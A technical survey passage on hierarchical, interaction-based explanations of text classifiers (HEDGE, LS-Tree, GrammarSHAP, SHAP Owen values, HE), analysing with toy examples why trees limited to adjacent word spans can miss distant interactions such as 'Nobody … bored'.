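HEDGE also relies on adjacency when it sets $m = 2$. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a word or phrase usually interacts strongly with its neighbours, and they cite ACD and the work of Jin and colleagues, among others, in support. They found that two neighbours performed well and that more neighbours improved the results further but required more computation. The restriction has no effect on the first two cuts, because there are no segments beyond the neighbours yet. It has the most effect near the bottom of the tree, where the neighbours may be single words. Suppose HEDGE has divided "i should be enjoying this" into "i", "should", "be" and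 "enjoying this". To estimate the interaction between "enjoying" and "this", it masks "i" and "should" in every run and varies only "be", so the estimate can't reflect any effect "should" has on how the two words combine.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues used the same interaction index to build the hierarchy from the bottom up, joining the two spans with the strongest interaction at each step. On an LSTM, this version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while the top-down version isolated "waste of good" halfway through. They attribute the difference to calculation errors, because the bottom level has more spans and less accurate estimates, and early mistakes carry over into later merges.

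The connecting rule may be a simpler reason. "Waste" and "good" aren't adjacent, so a program that can join only adjacent spans can't start with them. In the invented example, the three adjacent pairs that include "a" or "of" have an interaction of 0, and "good performance" has −0.05. None of these scores reveals the +0.35 interaction between "waste" and "good". Cutting from the top avoids the problem as long as the words in between are harmless, because it compares everything to the left of each candidate cut with everything to the right.

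### Tests of HEDGE

Chen and colleagues explained three classifiers: an LSTM, BERT, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short windows of consecutive words. They used sentences from SST and 2,000 full reviews from the film website IMDB. For the AOPC test they deleted the top-scored 20% of words:

| AOPC(20) | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
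|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |

SampleShapley, which estimates Shapley values from random samples (100 in this test), took about 200 times as much computation as HEDGE. HEDGE had the highest AOPC in every column, but its lead on SST was at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest gap was on IMDB with BERT, where HEDGE scored 0.411 and SampleShapley scored 0.355. When a smaller share of words was deleted, leave-one-out sometimes beat HEDGE.

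These figures can't show that one way of grouping words is better than another. Chen and colleagues ranked the single words at the bottom level of each hierarchy, and HEDGE scores a single word by running the model on that word alone, so any other tree over the same text, with or without the connecting rule, would give the same ranking and the same AOPC. The figures do support the scoring formula, which is what Chen and colleagues used the test for.

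Chen and colleagues designed a second measure, the cohesion score, for the groups themselves. They remove the highest-scoring span in the tree from the sentence and put its words back one by one at random positions. The score is the average fall in the probability of the predicted label over 100 shuffles. If the words in the span work together, scattering them should lower that probability. On the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. With BERT, HEDGE scored 0.124 and 0.103, which they took as a sign that BERT makes more use of context.

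The lead over ACD is about half a percentage point on SST and just over one on IMDB. Span length could explain this, because both methods can choose very long spans, and scattering a long span disrupts a sentence more than scattering a short one. The measure also doesn't distinguish a joint effect of the whole span from a joint effect of two words in it with filler between them.

Nine workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each method's top feature, limited to five words, for 100 IMDB reviews. They guessed whether the LSTM had labelled each review positive or negative, with a third option if they couldn't tell. Their guesses matched the model's prediction at a rate of 0.89 for HEDGE, 0.85 for LIME, 0.82 for leave-one-out, 0.78 for SampleShapley and 0.68 for ACD. HEDGE clearly beat ACD, the other hierarchical method, but LIME, which doesn't group words,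 scored only 0.04 lower than HEDGE. The workers never saw a tree. For HEDGE, they saw the span that, by construction, the model most confidently gives the predicted label, so they mainly had to agree with the model about a short phrase. They did so less often for BERT, where HEDGE's rate was 0.75.

The published examples are better evidence for the hierarchy. BERT correctly labelled one review positive, and HEDGE isolated "not a bad" at the first step. The LSTM labelled the same review negative, and in its tree "not" and "bad" didn't interact, so "bad" decided the outcome. In another positive review, BERT combined "never" with "fails" and the LSTM didn't, and again only BERT got the label right. A third review contained the words "bravura exercise in emptiness", and the LSTM wrongly labelled it positive. In HEDGE's tree, the error comes from "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive,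 while ACD's tree gives both "bravura" and "emptiness" the opposite of their usual sentiment. These are selected cases, but they show that when trees are computed from the model, two classifiers can get different trees for the same sentence, and the difference can suggest why one of them failed.

### Borrowing the tree from a grammatical parser

A constituency parser divides a sentence into phrases, then divides those into smaller phrases until it reaches single words. It would normally divide "a waste of good performance" into "a waste" and "of good performance", and the second part into "of" and "good performance". The grammar behind an ordinary parser builds each phrase from parts that directly follow one another. Single words are spans, and joining adjacent spans makes a longer span, so every group in the tree is a span.

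Following a constituency parse restricts groups more than the connecting rule does. "Waste of good" is a span but not a phrase, because "good" belongs with "performance". Likewise, "not a bad" is only a span in "not a bad movie", where the phrase is "a bad movie". HEDGE found "waste of good" and "not a bad" by analyzing the model, but no method that follows the parse could display either.

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, were early users of such a parse for explanation. (Jianbo Chen, of LS-Tree, and Hanjie Chen, of HEDGE, are different people.) They ran the Stanford constituency parser on each sentence and then ran the classifier once for every group in the tree, with padding in place of the other words. Let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of a chosen label for group $S$, minus the log-probability for padding alone. LS-Tree gives each word $i$ a score $w_i$ so that the sums of word scores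 come as close as possible to these values across the tree $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{S \in \mathcal{T}} \Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr]^2.$$

LIME fits its word scores similarly, but to random selections of words. LS-Tree uses only phrases, on the grounds that people wouldn't accept arbitrary combinations of words as meaningful.

In the toy classifier from the start, "not" has the value 0, "interesting" +2 and "not interesting" −1. The scores fitted to the two words alone are 0 and +2, and adding the phrase changes them to −1 and +1. LS-Tree uses this change to measure interaction. For any group, it leaves out all the larger groups that contain it, solves the fitting problem without the group and then with it, and compares the word scores. The signed version adds up the changes, which gives −2 here. The unsigned version is the ordinary distance between the two sets of scores,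 about 1.41. For a two-word phrase, the signed version is always two-thirds of the four-term interaction, which is −3 here. Since each group in the tree joins parts with the same parent, LS-Tree doesn't consider interactions between phrases in different branches, except where the branches meet.

Chen and Jordan relate their scores to the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's effect over all selections of the other words, weighting each selection equally. They rely on a theorem that fitting word scores to all possible groups produces Banzhaf values. But the proof in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) includes a constant in the fitted formula, and LS-Tree's formula has none. This changes the scores for the toy phrase. Its tree contains all the possible groups, so LS-Tree should return the Banzhaf values of −1.5 and +0.5, but it returns −1 and +1. The scores are still a reasonable summary of the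 phrase values, but the game-theoretic justification doesn't hold for the formula as published.

Chen and Jordan applied the method to words that signal contrast. They divided the interaction score of the phrase that joins such a word to its companions by the score of an average group. For BERT on SST, the ratio was 2.1 for "but" and 1.7 for "not". A linear model, which can't represent interactions, had a ratio of 0 for both. BERT also seemed to distinguish two uses of "while", though the evidence is only three Yelp reviews, too few to establish a pattern. The ratio was 2.17 in the review where the word meant "whereas", and 0.06 and 0.08 in the two where it referred to time.

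"Not" alone had a ratio of 4.4 for BERT on SST. Chen and Jordan concluded from this that the models attach sentiment to the word itself, perhaps because it is more common in negative reviews. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the one for the phrase, because LS-Tree's interaction score for a single word is the model's value for that word alone.

### Shapley values for whole phrases

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a constituency parse, produced by the Berkeley Neural Parser, but scores phrases directly. It takes one level of the tree at a time, from single words up to complete sentences, and treats each phrase at that level as a single player, whose words are all masked or revealed together. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's procedure for estimating Shapley values with a weighted linear fit, then gives each phrase a score.

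Standard KernelSHAP fills masked positions with words from other texts. Mosca and colleagues found that this was slow, that it highlighted only phrases whose sentiment agreed with the overall prediction, and that it gave too much weight to the token that separates texts. They filled the positions with BERT's mask token instead, which made the program about 60 times faster. On a laptop, GrammarSHAP averaged 183 seconds per text, compared with 3,554 seconds for a version that computes word scores and adds them up along the same tree.

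Shapley values make it difficult to read interactions from the levels of the tree. A Shapley value splits an interaction between two words evenly. If both words are in a phrase, their halves add up to the full interaction, which the phrase's score also includes. If only one is in the phrase, both that word and the phrase get half. So when a model has only interactions between pairs of words, every phrase's score equals the sum of its words' scores. In the toy example, "not" and "interesting" score −1.5 and +0.5 and the phrase scores −1, so comparing the levels doesn't reveal the interaction of −3. Apart from estimation errors, only interactions among three or more words can make a phrase's score differ from the sum of its words' scores.

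Mosca and colleagues compared explanations by eye and left a quantitative evaluation to later work. They judged GrammarSHAP better than its competitors at finding phrases with positive and negative sentiment in the same review. Its groups are always spans because the parse supplies only spans. Mosca and colleagues point out that the scoring step doesn't require this, since it accepts any set of word positions as a player.

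### Owen values and the SHAP library

The fastest method in that comparison, at two seconds per text, was the partition explainer of SHAP, a widely used software library based on Lundberg and Lee's work. It calculates Owen values by working down a tree and applying the Shapley calculation at each branching to divide a group's credit between its two parts. Each part's credit is the average of what it adds when the other part is absent and what it adds when the other part is present.

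The invented classifier for "a waste of good performance" shows how much this saves when the tree first separates "a waste of" from "good performance". Computing an ordinary Shapley value for "good" requires all 16 selections of the other four words. The Owen value requires only four, because "a waste of" is either wholly visible or wholly masked. Adding "good" changes the probability of the negative label by −0.30 when nothing else is visible, −0.35 when "performance" is visible, +0.05 when "a waste of" is visible, and 0 when both are. The average, −0.15, is the Owen value for "good". The same calculation gives −0.025 for "performance", and the two add up to −0.175, the score of "good performance".

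Each level in the tree doubles the number of contexts for a word. In a balanced tree over $n$ words, every word is about $\log_2 n$ levels down and has about $n$ contexts, so the total work grows with $n^2$ rather than $2^n$. But the scores of two parts always add up to the score of their group, so a standard Owen tree has no separate number for an interaction. SHAP has a setting that changes this by evaluating each part only with its surroundings masked, or only with them visible. If the surroundings are always masked in the toy phrase, "not" gets 0, "interesting" gets +2, and the group that contains both gets the remaining −3, which is the true interaction.

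For text, the tree comes by default from the masker, the part of the library that hides words. A Chinese-language blog post, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, traces the code of versions 0.39 and 0.40 on the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The program starts from single tokens and repeatedly joins neighbours, first into "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no", then into longer spans, until it joins the two halves of the sentence near the top of the tree. It chooses the merges from the tokens alone, without using the classifier, and joins "no" to "have" before joining either to "taste".

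The explainer often stops before it reaches single words because the number of model runs is limited. It uses them first on the groups with the largest effects and treats the rest as units. In the film review in SHAP's *text plot* example, "Many of the jokes fall flat." gets a single score of −0.775. A longer sentence, "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either", gets +0.977 as one block, which doesn't show how its two negations combine. The library's guide to the *Partition explainer* defends leaving credit on such groups on the grounds that a contiguous chunk of text makes sense as a unit.

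These groups are spans because of the default tree, but the explainer accepts any hierarchical clustering of the input that a user supplies, including one whose groups have gaps. Researchers are still looking for better trees. For images, ShapBPT (2026) calculates Owen values on a tree that it derives from the image itself.

A dependency parse is one way to get groups with gaps. It links each word to the word it modifies or completes, however far apart they are, instead of dividing the sentence into phrases. In "The film was not very good", both "not" and "very" link to "good". The link between "not" and "good" gives the group "not … good", which skips "very".

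A word and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, usually form an unbroken span, because the links in most English sentences don't cross. An exception is "A review appeared yesterday of the sequel", where "of the sequel" depends on "review" but the verb comes between them. A program would therefore have to join words link by link to get groups with gaps from ordinary sentences. Even then, the classifier may combine different words, because a link shows only that two words are grammatically related.

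## What adjacent-only groups cannot show

"Nobody in the audience was bored" is praise, even though "bored" is a negative word. Suppose a classifier outputs −2 for "bored" alone, 0 for "Nobody" alone, +1 for the two together and 0 for neither, and the other four words never affect the output. The interaction between "Nobody" and "bored" is then 1 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = +3. These are the first and last words, so the only group of adjacent words that contains both is the whole sentence.

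A tree that follows the connecting rule might divide the sentence into "Nobody in the audience", which scores 0, and "was bored", which scores −2. The whole sentence scores +1. A reader can tell from these scores that the halves have an interaction of +3, but not which words it comes from. The tree and all its scores would be the same if the interaction were between "audience" and "was". If a word in the middle carried sentiment, as in "Nobody in the restless audience was bored", the score for the whole sentence would include its effect too.

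The interaction doesn't help a program choose a tree either. HEDGE picks the cut with the weakest interaction, but all five possible first cuts separate "Nobody" from "bored", so they all have an interaction of +3. Every later cut has an interaction of 0. The adjacent-only rule allows 42 trees for six words, and which one the reader sees depends on how the program breaks ties. Without the rule, a program could join "Nobody" and "bored" first and show their joint score of +1.

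### Two classifiers with the same span scores

A three-word text is enough to prove that span scores can leave out information. Suppose the words are a, b and c, and every span scores 0 except the full text, which scores 3. At least two classifiers produce these scores. The pair classifier outputs 3 whenever a and c are both present, with or without b. The triple classifier outputs 3 only when all three words are present.

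| Words the model receives | Pair classifier | Triple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| a, b or c alone | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 3 |
| a and c | 3 | 0 |

The two classifiers differ only on the group {a, c}, which isn't a span. A method that uses only span scores must therefore give both the same explanation, however it chooses its tree. Both patterns are plausible in real text. In "isn't a success", a classifier could combine "isn't" with "success" and ignore "a". In an idiom such as "kick the bucket", it might need all three words.

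The problem gets worse as the gap widens. For a set of three or more words, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the separate effects of the words and the interactions of all smaller sets among them. Write $v(i{:}j)$ for the score of the span from word $i$ to word $j$. Then

$$v(i{:}j) - v(i{+}1{:}j) - v(i{:}j{-}1) + v(i{+}1{:}j{-}1)$$

is the sum of all interactions whose first word is $i$ and whose last word is $j$, because any other interaction cancels out. If $i$ and $j$ are adjacent, the sum has only one term, so span scores identify the interaction exactly. With $g$ words in between, each of them may or may not take part, which gives $2^g$ possible sets. For "Nobody" and "bored" the formula gives 1 − (−2) − 0 + 0 = +3, and 16 different sets of words could be responsible. This is true even if the reader has the scores of all 21 spans. A single tree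 displays 11 of them.

The proof applies only to spans scored in isolation, with every other word masked. Masking only b runs the model on a and c together, a combination that isolated adjacent spans never test. Leave-one-out does this to score b, which gets 0 for the pair classifier and 3 for the triple classifier. Shapley values also differ: a, b and c get 1.5, 0 and 1.5 for the pair classifier, and 1 each for the triple classifier. A list of word scores can therefore distinguish these two classifiers even though a tree of isolated spans can't.

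The proof also does not cover some methods that follow the connecting rule. If a tree joins a and b first, the Owen value of b is 0 for the pair classifier and 0.75 for the triple classifier, because one of the four contexts for b contains both other words. Contextual decomposition is not covered either, because it scores a phrase from a run on the full text. HEDGE is only a partial exception. It runs the model on a and c while estimating its second cut, but only one cut is left by then and the scores it displays come from isolated spans, so both classifiers get the same HEDGE tree. Even when a method gives the two classifiers different word scores, a reader still has to infer that a and c act together, because no group in the tree contains just those two words.

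We cannot tell the two classifiers apart from how interactions usually behave. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reported for a sentiment task that strong interactions among several words usually come with strong interactions among fewer of the same words, with its measure of this above 80%. That pattern would appear with either classifier, because *ProxySPEX* measures interactions with Fourier coefficients, which compare the model's average output when an even number of a group's words is present with its average output when an odd number is. By that definition, the triple classifier has a term of equal size for each of the three pairs, even though the span scores rule out interactions between a and b and between b and c.

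### Which combinations suffer

The loss depends on how far apart the words are and what lies between them. These examples show which words a person has to combine and how long the smallest span containing them is:

| Case | Example | Words to combine | Smallest span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent negation | "not interesting" | not, interesting | 2 of 2 words |
| Distant negation | "Nobody in the audience was bored" | Nobody, bored | 6 of 6 |
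| Conditional | "It would be a great film if it had a plot" | would, great, if | 6 of 11 |
| Comparative | "The trailer is funnier than the film" | trailer, funnier, film | 6 of 7 |
| Split expression | "The ending let every fan of the series down" | let, down | 7 of 9 |
| Agreement | "The keys to the cabinet is missing" | keys, is | 5 of 7 |

Spans handle adjacent negation without loss. They also work when the words in between belong to the combination, like "very" in "not very good", or are harmless, like "of" in "waste of good". Distant negation is harder because the subject of a sentence can be any length, and every word added to it makes the shortest useful span longer.

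In the conditional, "would" and "if" make the praise hypothetical. The comparative criticises the film, but swapping "trailer" and "film" would make it a compliment, so a classifier has to combine both nouns with "funnier". The shortest phrase containing all three is "trailer is funnier than the film". Agreement matters for classifiers that judge grammar, though not for sentiment. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) study a language model on one such task, judging whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable.

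In tasks with two input texts, the relevant words can be even further apart. In natural language inference, a classifier predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from Ju and colleagues, the premise contains the words "buffet" and "available", the hypothesis contains "has a buffet", and the model predicts entailment. They identify "has a" and "available" as the key combination. Their method, which drops the connecting rule, joins the two occurrences of "buffet" first and joins "has a" with "available" two steps later.

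Ju and colleagues overstate the problem when they claim in their preprint that a tree of spans can't relate "has a" to "available" until the whole input forms one group. In their figure, "available" comes directly before the separator between the two texts, so the connecting rule allows a fairly short span from "available" across the separator to "has a". That group would be awkward to read, and a program may never select it. The two occurrences of "buffet" are a better example of the problem, because the smallest span that contains both also contains nearly everything else in the figure.

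Their other example is the positive review "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring". They want to join "courage" with "is inspiring". The smallest span that contains both has nine of the sentence's eleven words, including "repression", which is negative on its own. But it isn't clear that the classifier does more than add up the effects of "courage" and "inspiring". Both words are positive, so adding them up could be enough to reach the right label.

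Even a classifier that only adds up evidence can appear to have an interaction here, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose each word adds 2 to the log-odds of the positive label, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the negative label's. Starting from log-odds of 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word and to 0.98 with both. The interaction is 0 in log-odds but 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28 in probability. The leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues' method measures changes in probability and ignores the sign of an interaction, so it could join "courage" and "is inspiring" for this reason alone. The same effect occurs between any two words that strongly support the same label, however far apart they are.

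### What the architecture proves

All of these examples concern words that a reader needs to combine, but a faithful explanation also depends on whether the classifier combines them. Ju and colleagues give two reasons to think that modern classifiers do.

The first is about transformers, which use self-attention to relate all the words in a text to one another in parallel. Ju and colleagues conclude that considering only neighbouring text is incompatible with how these models work.

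A transformer can therefore combine distant words directly, but a trained one may not rely on such combinations. Training determines how much information each position takes from the others, and it could leave distant words with hardly any influence. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) compared attention before and after training in the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. Training produced a strong bias toward adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) and tokens at the maximum distance in all three, though its exact form varied. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured attention in four models over distances of 5 to 100 tokens. Attention fell exponentially at first and then levelled off, at a different rate in each model.

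So attention in trained models is far from uniform, but it isn't limited to neighbouring words. It is also only indirect evidence about interactions. If a classifier attends to two distant words and adds up their effects, the interaction between them is zero. Two words can also interact without attending to each other, if a later layer combines what each has contributed to a third position.

The internal values that a model computes for each token provide another kind of indirect evidence. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, linked every token to the earlier token with the most similar values and checked how often connected groups of four tokens were unbroken spans. In the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, such spans became more common from the lowest layers to the middle ones, then less common. Shuffling the input reduced them. Sakajo and colleagues think this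 is because the models organise neighbouring tokens into local units before distributing the information or forming non-local structures. If that is right, a tree of spans might describe the middle layers better than the final ones, which are closer to the prediction. But similar internal values don't show that two tokens have a joint effect on the output.

The argument from architecture is also weak because an LSTM can learn to combine words that are far apart, even though it reads one word at a time. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small LSTMs and transformers to recognise artificial languages. One of these, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested brackets of two types, so an opening bracket may be far from the one that closes it. The incorrect strings were minimally altered versions of correct ones, which made it hard to succeed with a crude shortcut. With a single layer and a state of 20 numbers,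 the models reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test strings. To do that, they had to match distant brackets, which the LSTM did without self-attention.

### What the task requires

Ju and colleagues' second reason is that language tasks often need joint reasoning over different parts of the input. This is a better argument, since a model that performs well on such a task must combine those parts somehow. Natural language inference is the clearest case, because whether "has a buffet" follows depends on what the premise says about a buffet.

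A correct answer on one example doesn't prove that the model compared the premise and hypothesis. It may have learned a shortcut, such as predicting contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody". In that case, a faithful explanation should highlight "nobody" and show no link to the premise.

Some evidence suggests that large language models do use these combinations. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that searches for interactions in inputs of up to about a thousand features, and tested it on three long-input datasets that require a model to combine several parts of the input. Explanations with interactions reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than explanations that scored each part separately. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers draw on more than one passage, the interactions the method found matched those marked by human annotators. These results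 support the argument about joint reasoning, although *SPEX* doesn't use them to measure how interaction varies with distance.

*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) gives little support to a rule that allows no gap at all between grouped words. It proposes that for most natural text, a short stretch of nearby words is enough to predict the next word. But "short" there means up to 32 tokens, longer than many of the film-review sentences in this literature. All the single-sentence examples in the table above would count as short context. Predicting the next word is also a different task from labelling a whole text.

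### How interaction changes with distance

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured interaction against distance directly. They trained a one-layer LSTM to predict the next word in Wikipedia text and then ran it on English sentences with known grammatical structure. Contextual decomposition gave them $h_A$, the part of the network's state that came from the words in group $A$. For two groups, they calculated

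$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B}\rVert},$$

where the double bars denote the size of a list of numbers. The result, which they call decompositional interdependence, is 0 if the contributions of the two groups simply add up.

Jumelet and Zuidema list this work among extensions of contextual decomposition that let only contiguous groups interact. That description fits the trees of ACD, but Saphra and Lopez applied their formula to pairs of non-adjacent words. They avoided HEDGE because it assumes a hierarchical structure, which was part of what they wanted to test.

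On average, interdependence fell as the number of words between a pair increased. Among pairs the same number of words apart, it also generally fell with syntactic distance, the number of links between two words in a dependency parse. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" but four from "the", although only one word separates "trick" from "the". The decrease with syntactic distance was clearest for words far apart in the sentence. It occurred both for word classes such as nouns and adjectives and for classes such as determiners and prepositions.

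They also studied how an LSTM learns a link across a gap, using artificial text in which an opening symbol predicted a closing symbol several positions later, as "either" predicts "or". In one version, the sequences in between were random and appeared nowhere else. In another, they came from a list of 100 phrases that also appeared often elsewhere in the training text. The network trained on random sequences learned to predict the closing symbol mainly from the opening one, whatever came between them. The network trained on familiar phrases learned the link sooner, but it relied on the combination of the opening symbol and the phrase, and it failed when an unfamiliar phrase filled the gap. As with the pair and triple classifiers, the words in a gap can be irrelevant to a link or essential to it, depending on the training data.

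Singhvi, Misra and colleagues made similar measurements on two transformers in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025). GPT-2 predicts the next token from the ones before it, and BERT predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. They calculated a Shapley version of the four-term interaction for pairs of tokens and divided its size by the size of the output for the full text. In both models, interaction fell steadily as the distance between the tokens rose from one to six. It also fell as the pair moved further from the token being predicted.

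These results support the assumption about neighbouring words that Chen and colleagues built into HEDGE, but interaction falls only modestly with distance. In the plots, it ranges from about 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from about 0.21 to 0.28 for BERT, so tokens six positions apart keep roughly three-quarters of the highest value. A seven-token text also has more non-adjacent pairs (15) than adjacent ones (6). If interaction fell in a straight line from 0.62 to 0.48 over those distances, the adjacent pairs would account for only about 31% of the total.

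That calculation probably exaggerates the importance of distant pairs. The measure records only the size of an interaction, so random errors in the estimate can't cancel out, and even pairs with no interaction would have positive values. Some of the interaction that remains at a distance of six may therefore be noise. Also, neither model was a text classifier, and many interactions that help predict a word may not affect a sentiment label.

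The evidence on grammar is weaker than the evidence on distance. Singhvi and colleagues describe a strong correlation in GPT-2 between interaction and syntactic closeness, but at fixed positions the correlations between interaction and syntactic distance were only −0.05 to −0.09. They had the expected sign, but even the largest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. BERT's correlations were equally small, some positive and some negative. An earlier preprint of the same work, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the strong syntactic effect in BERT and not in GPT-2. The preprint used sentences of up to 50 tokens and the final paper used 20. Since the conclusion reversed between versions, neither is good evidence that a program can use a parse to decide which words to group.

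The result for idioms is more convincing. In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more than the average pair of tokens the same distance apart. Interaction was higher in expressions whose words lose their usual meanings, like "close call", than in those whose words keep them, like "near miss". This suggests that interaction depends on how the words' meanings combine as well as on how often the words occur together. So the distance between two words is a poor substitute for measuring their interaction in the sentence itself.

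*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared the interactions between tokens that pairs of large language models used for the same prompt. The interactions that both models shared were stronger and tended to involve fewer tokens, while the others largely cancelled each other out. This is a reason to look for small groups first, but the comparison didn't account for the distance between the tokens.

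*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tested how well a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal values, could recover grammatical links. For links between a negation and the word it negates, the share recovered fell almost exactly with the logarithm of the distance. Moving the words from one word apart to two therefore reduced recovery by about as much as moving them from four to eight. Other links, such as those to subordinate clauses, didn't follow this pattern. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these figures don't measure interaction. But if a classifier also fails to connect negations to distant words, it may treat "Nobody" and "bored" as unrelated when enough words come between them. A faithful explanation of that classifier should then show no interaction between the two words, even though readers would expect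 one.

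## Merging any two groups, adjacent or not

Ju and colleagues designed their method, HE (for "hierarchical explanation"), to find pairs like "Nobody" and "bored". It builds a tree upward from single words, as ACD does, but at every step it can join any two groups, adjacent or not. This requires a measure of interaction that works for any two sets of words, which HE derives from an existing attribution method, such as leave-one-out or LIME.

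### Interaction as a change in attribution scores

If two groups affect the output independently, masking one of them shouldn't change the attribution score of the other. HE measures how much the scores do change. Write $a(A)$ for the score that the chosen attribution method gives group $A$, and $a_{-B}(A)$ for the score it gives $A$ while $B$ is masked. The interaction score of the two groups is

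$$\phi(A,B) = \bigl|a(A) - a_{-B}(A)\bigr| + \bigl|a(B) - a_{-A}(B)\bigr|.$$

In the inference example about a buffet, LIME gives "Buffet" a high score, but the score drops sharply when "buffet" in the other text is masked, so the two words have a high interaction score.

The toy phrase "not interesting" shows how the formula works with leave-one-out. In the full phrase, "not" scores −3. With "interesting" masked, removing "not" leaves the output at 0, so its score becomes 0, a change of 3. The score of "interesting" changes from −1 to +2 when "not" is masked, also a change of 3. The total is 6, twice the size of the true interaction of −3.

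Leave-one-out always gives this result. Let $X$ be the set of all words in the text and $v$ the model's output. Then

$$a(A) = v(X) - v(X \setminus A), \qquad a_{-B}(A) = v(X \setminus B) - v(X \setminus (A \cup B)),$$

and the difference between the two is

$$v(X) - v(X \setminus A) - v(X \setminus B) + v(X \setminus (A \cup B)).$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves this expression unchanged, so both changes in the formula for $\phi$ are equal, and $\phi$ is twice the absolute value of the expression. The factor of two doesn't affect which pair scores highest. The expression is the four-term difference that defines an interaction, except that the rest of the text is visible instead of masked. HE therefore measures how two groups interact within the sentence being explained.

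In their preprint, Ju and colleagues gave this derivation and claimed that HEDGE's interaction score was a special case of their own. That claim is too broad, because HEDGE averages the four-term difference over several selections of neighbouring spans, while HE with leave-one-out calculates it for a single selection containing all the other words. The published paper omits both the claim and the derivation.

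The absolute value matters more than the factor of two. HEDGE keeps the sign of an interaction, and the preprint argues that this ignores groups that reduce each other's scores. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and a classifier outputs +2 if at least one of these words is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0, because masking one leaves the other in place. The four-term difference is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, so $\phi$ is 4. HE joins the two words and gives the pair a score of +2, revealing evidence that leave-one-out missed. But a high $\phi$ doesn't show whether two words change each other's effect, like "not" and "interesting", or merely duplicate it.

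### Joining the strongest pair

HE builds the hierarchy with a greedy procedure, which makes the best available join at each step and never reverses it:

1. Treat every word as a group of its own.
2. Calculate $\phi$ for every pair of current groups.
3. Join the pair with the highest $\phi$ and give the new group an attribution score.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when one group contains all the words.

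Consider "Nobody was really bored" and an invented classifier. It outputs −2 for "bored", −3 for "really bored", +1 for "Nobody" with "bored", and +0.5 for all three words. Without "bored" it outputs 0, and "was" never has any effect. With leave-one-out, the first step compares six pairs:

| Pair | Four-term difference | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, bored | 0.5 + 3 − 0 + 0 = +3.5 | 7 |
| Nobody, really | 0.5 + 3 − 1 − 2 = +0.5 | 1 |
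| really, bored | 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5 | 1 |
| was with any other word | 0 | 0 |

HE joins "Nobody" and "bored" first. The new group has a $\phi$ of 1 with "really" and 0 with "was", so "really" joins next and "was" comes last.

If the program could join only adjacent groups, it would have three pairs to choose from at the start, and it would join "really" and "bored" first because their $\phi$ of 1 is the highest. Every interaction score at the next step would be 0. The strong interaction between "Nobody" and "bored" would affect only the last join, when just one pair is left.

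In this tree, "nobody" has an attribution score of +3.5 and "bored" has a score of +0.5, because masking "bored" lowers the output from +0.5 to 0. The pair also scores +0.5, although the classifier outputs +1 for those two words alone. Leave-one-out scores depend on the rest of the text, so they don't meet Jin and colleagues' requirement of context independence. Adding the two words' scores and subtracting the pair's score still gives the interaction: 3.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.5.

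HE can also distinguish the pair classifier from the triple classifier, even though the two gave identical scores for every isolated span of a, b and c. For the pair classifier, a and c have a $\phi$ of 6 and the other pairs have 0, so HE joins a and c first. For the triple classifier, all three pairs have a $\phi$ of 6, so the order depends on how the program breaks ties. If HE joins a and c first here too, that group scores 3 for both classifiers, and the reader has to tell them apart by the score of b, which is 0 for the pair classifier and 3 for the triple classifier.

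### Reusing LIME's samples

Leave-one-out suits this procedure because masking one more group takes only one more run of the model. In the preprint, Ju and colleagues warned that basing HE on LIME would take a lot of computation, because every interaction score would need a new set of copies of the text with random words removed.

The published version avoids this by drawing 2,000 copies for each text and reusing them throughout. To find the LIME scores with a group masked, the program drops every copy that contains the group and refits the linear formula to the rest, which requires no further runs of the model. Reusing the copies also makes the comparison more stable. LIME's scores vary with the random sample, so if each fit used new copies, chance differences could look like interactions.

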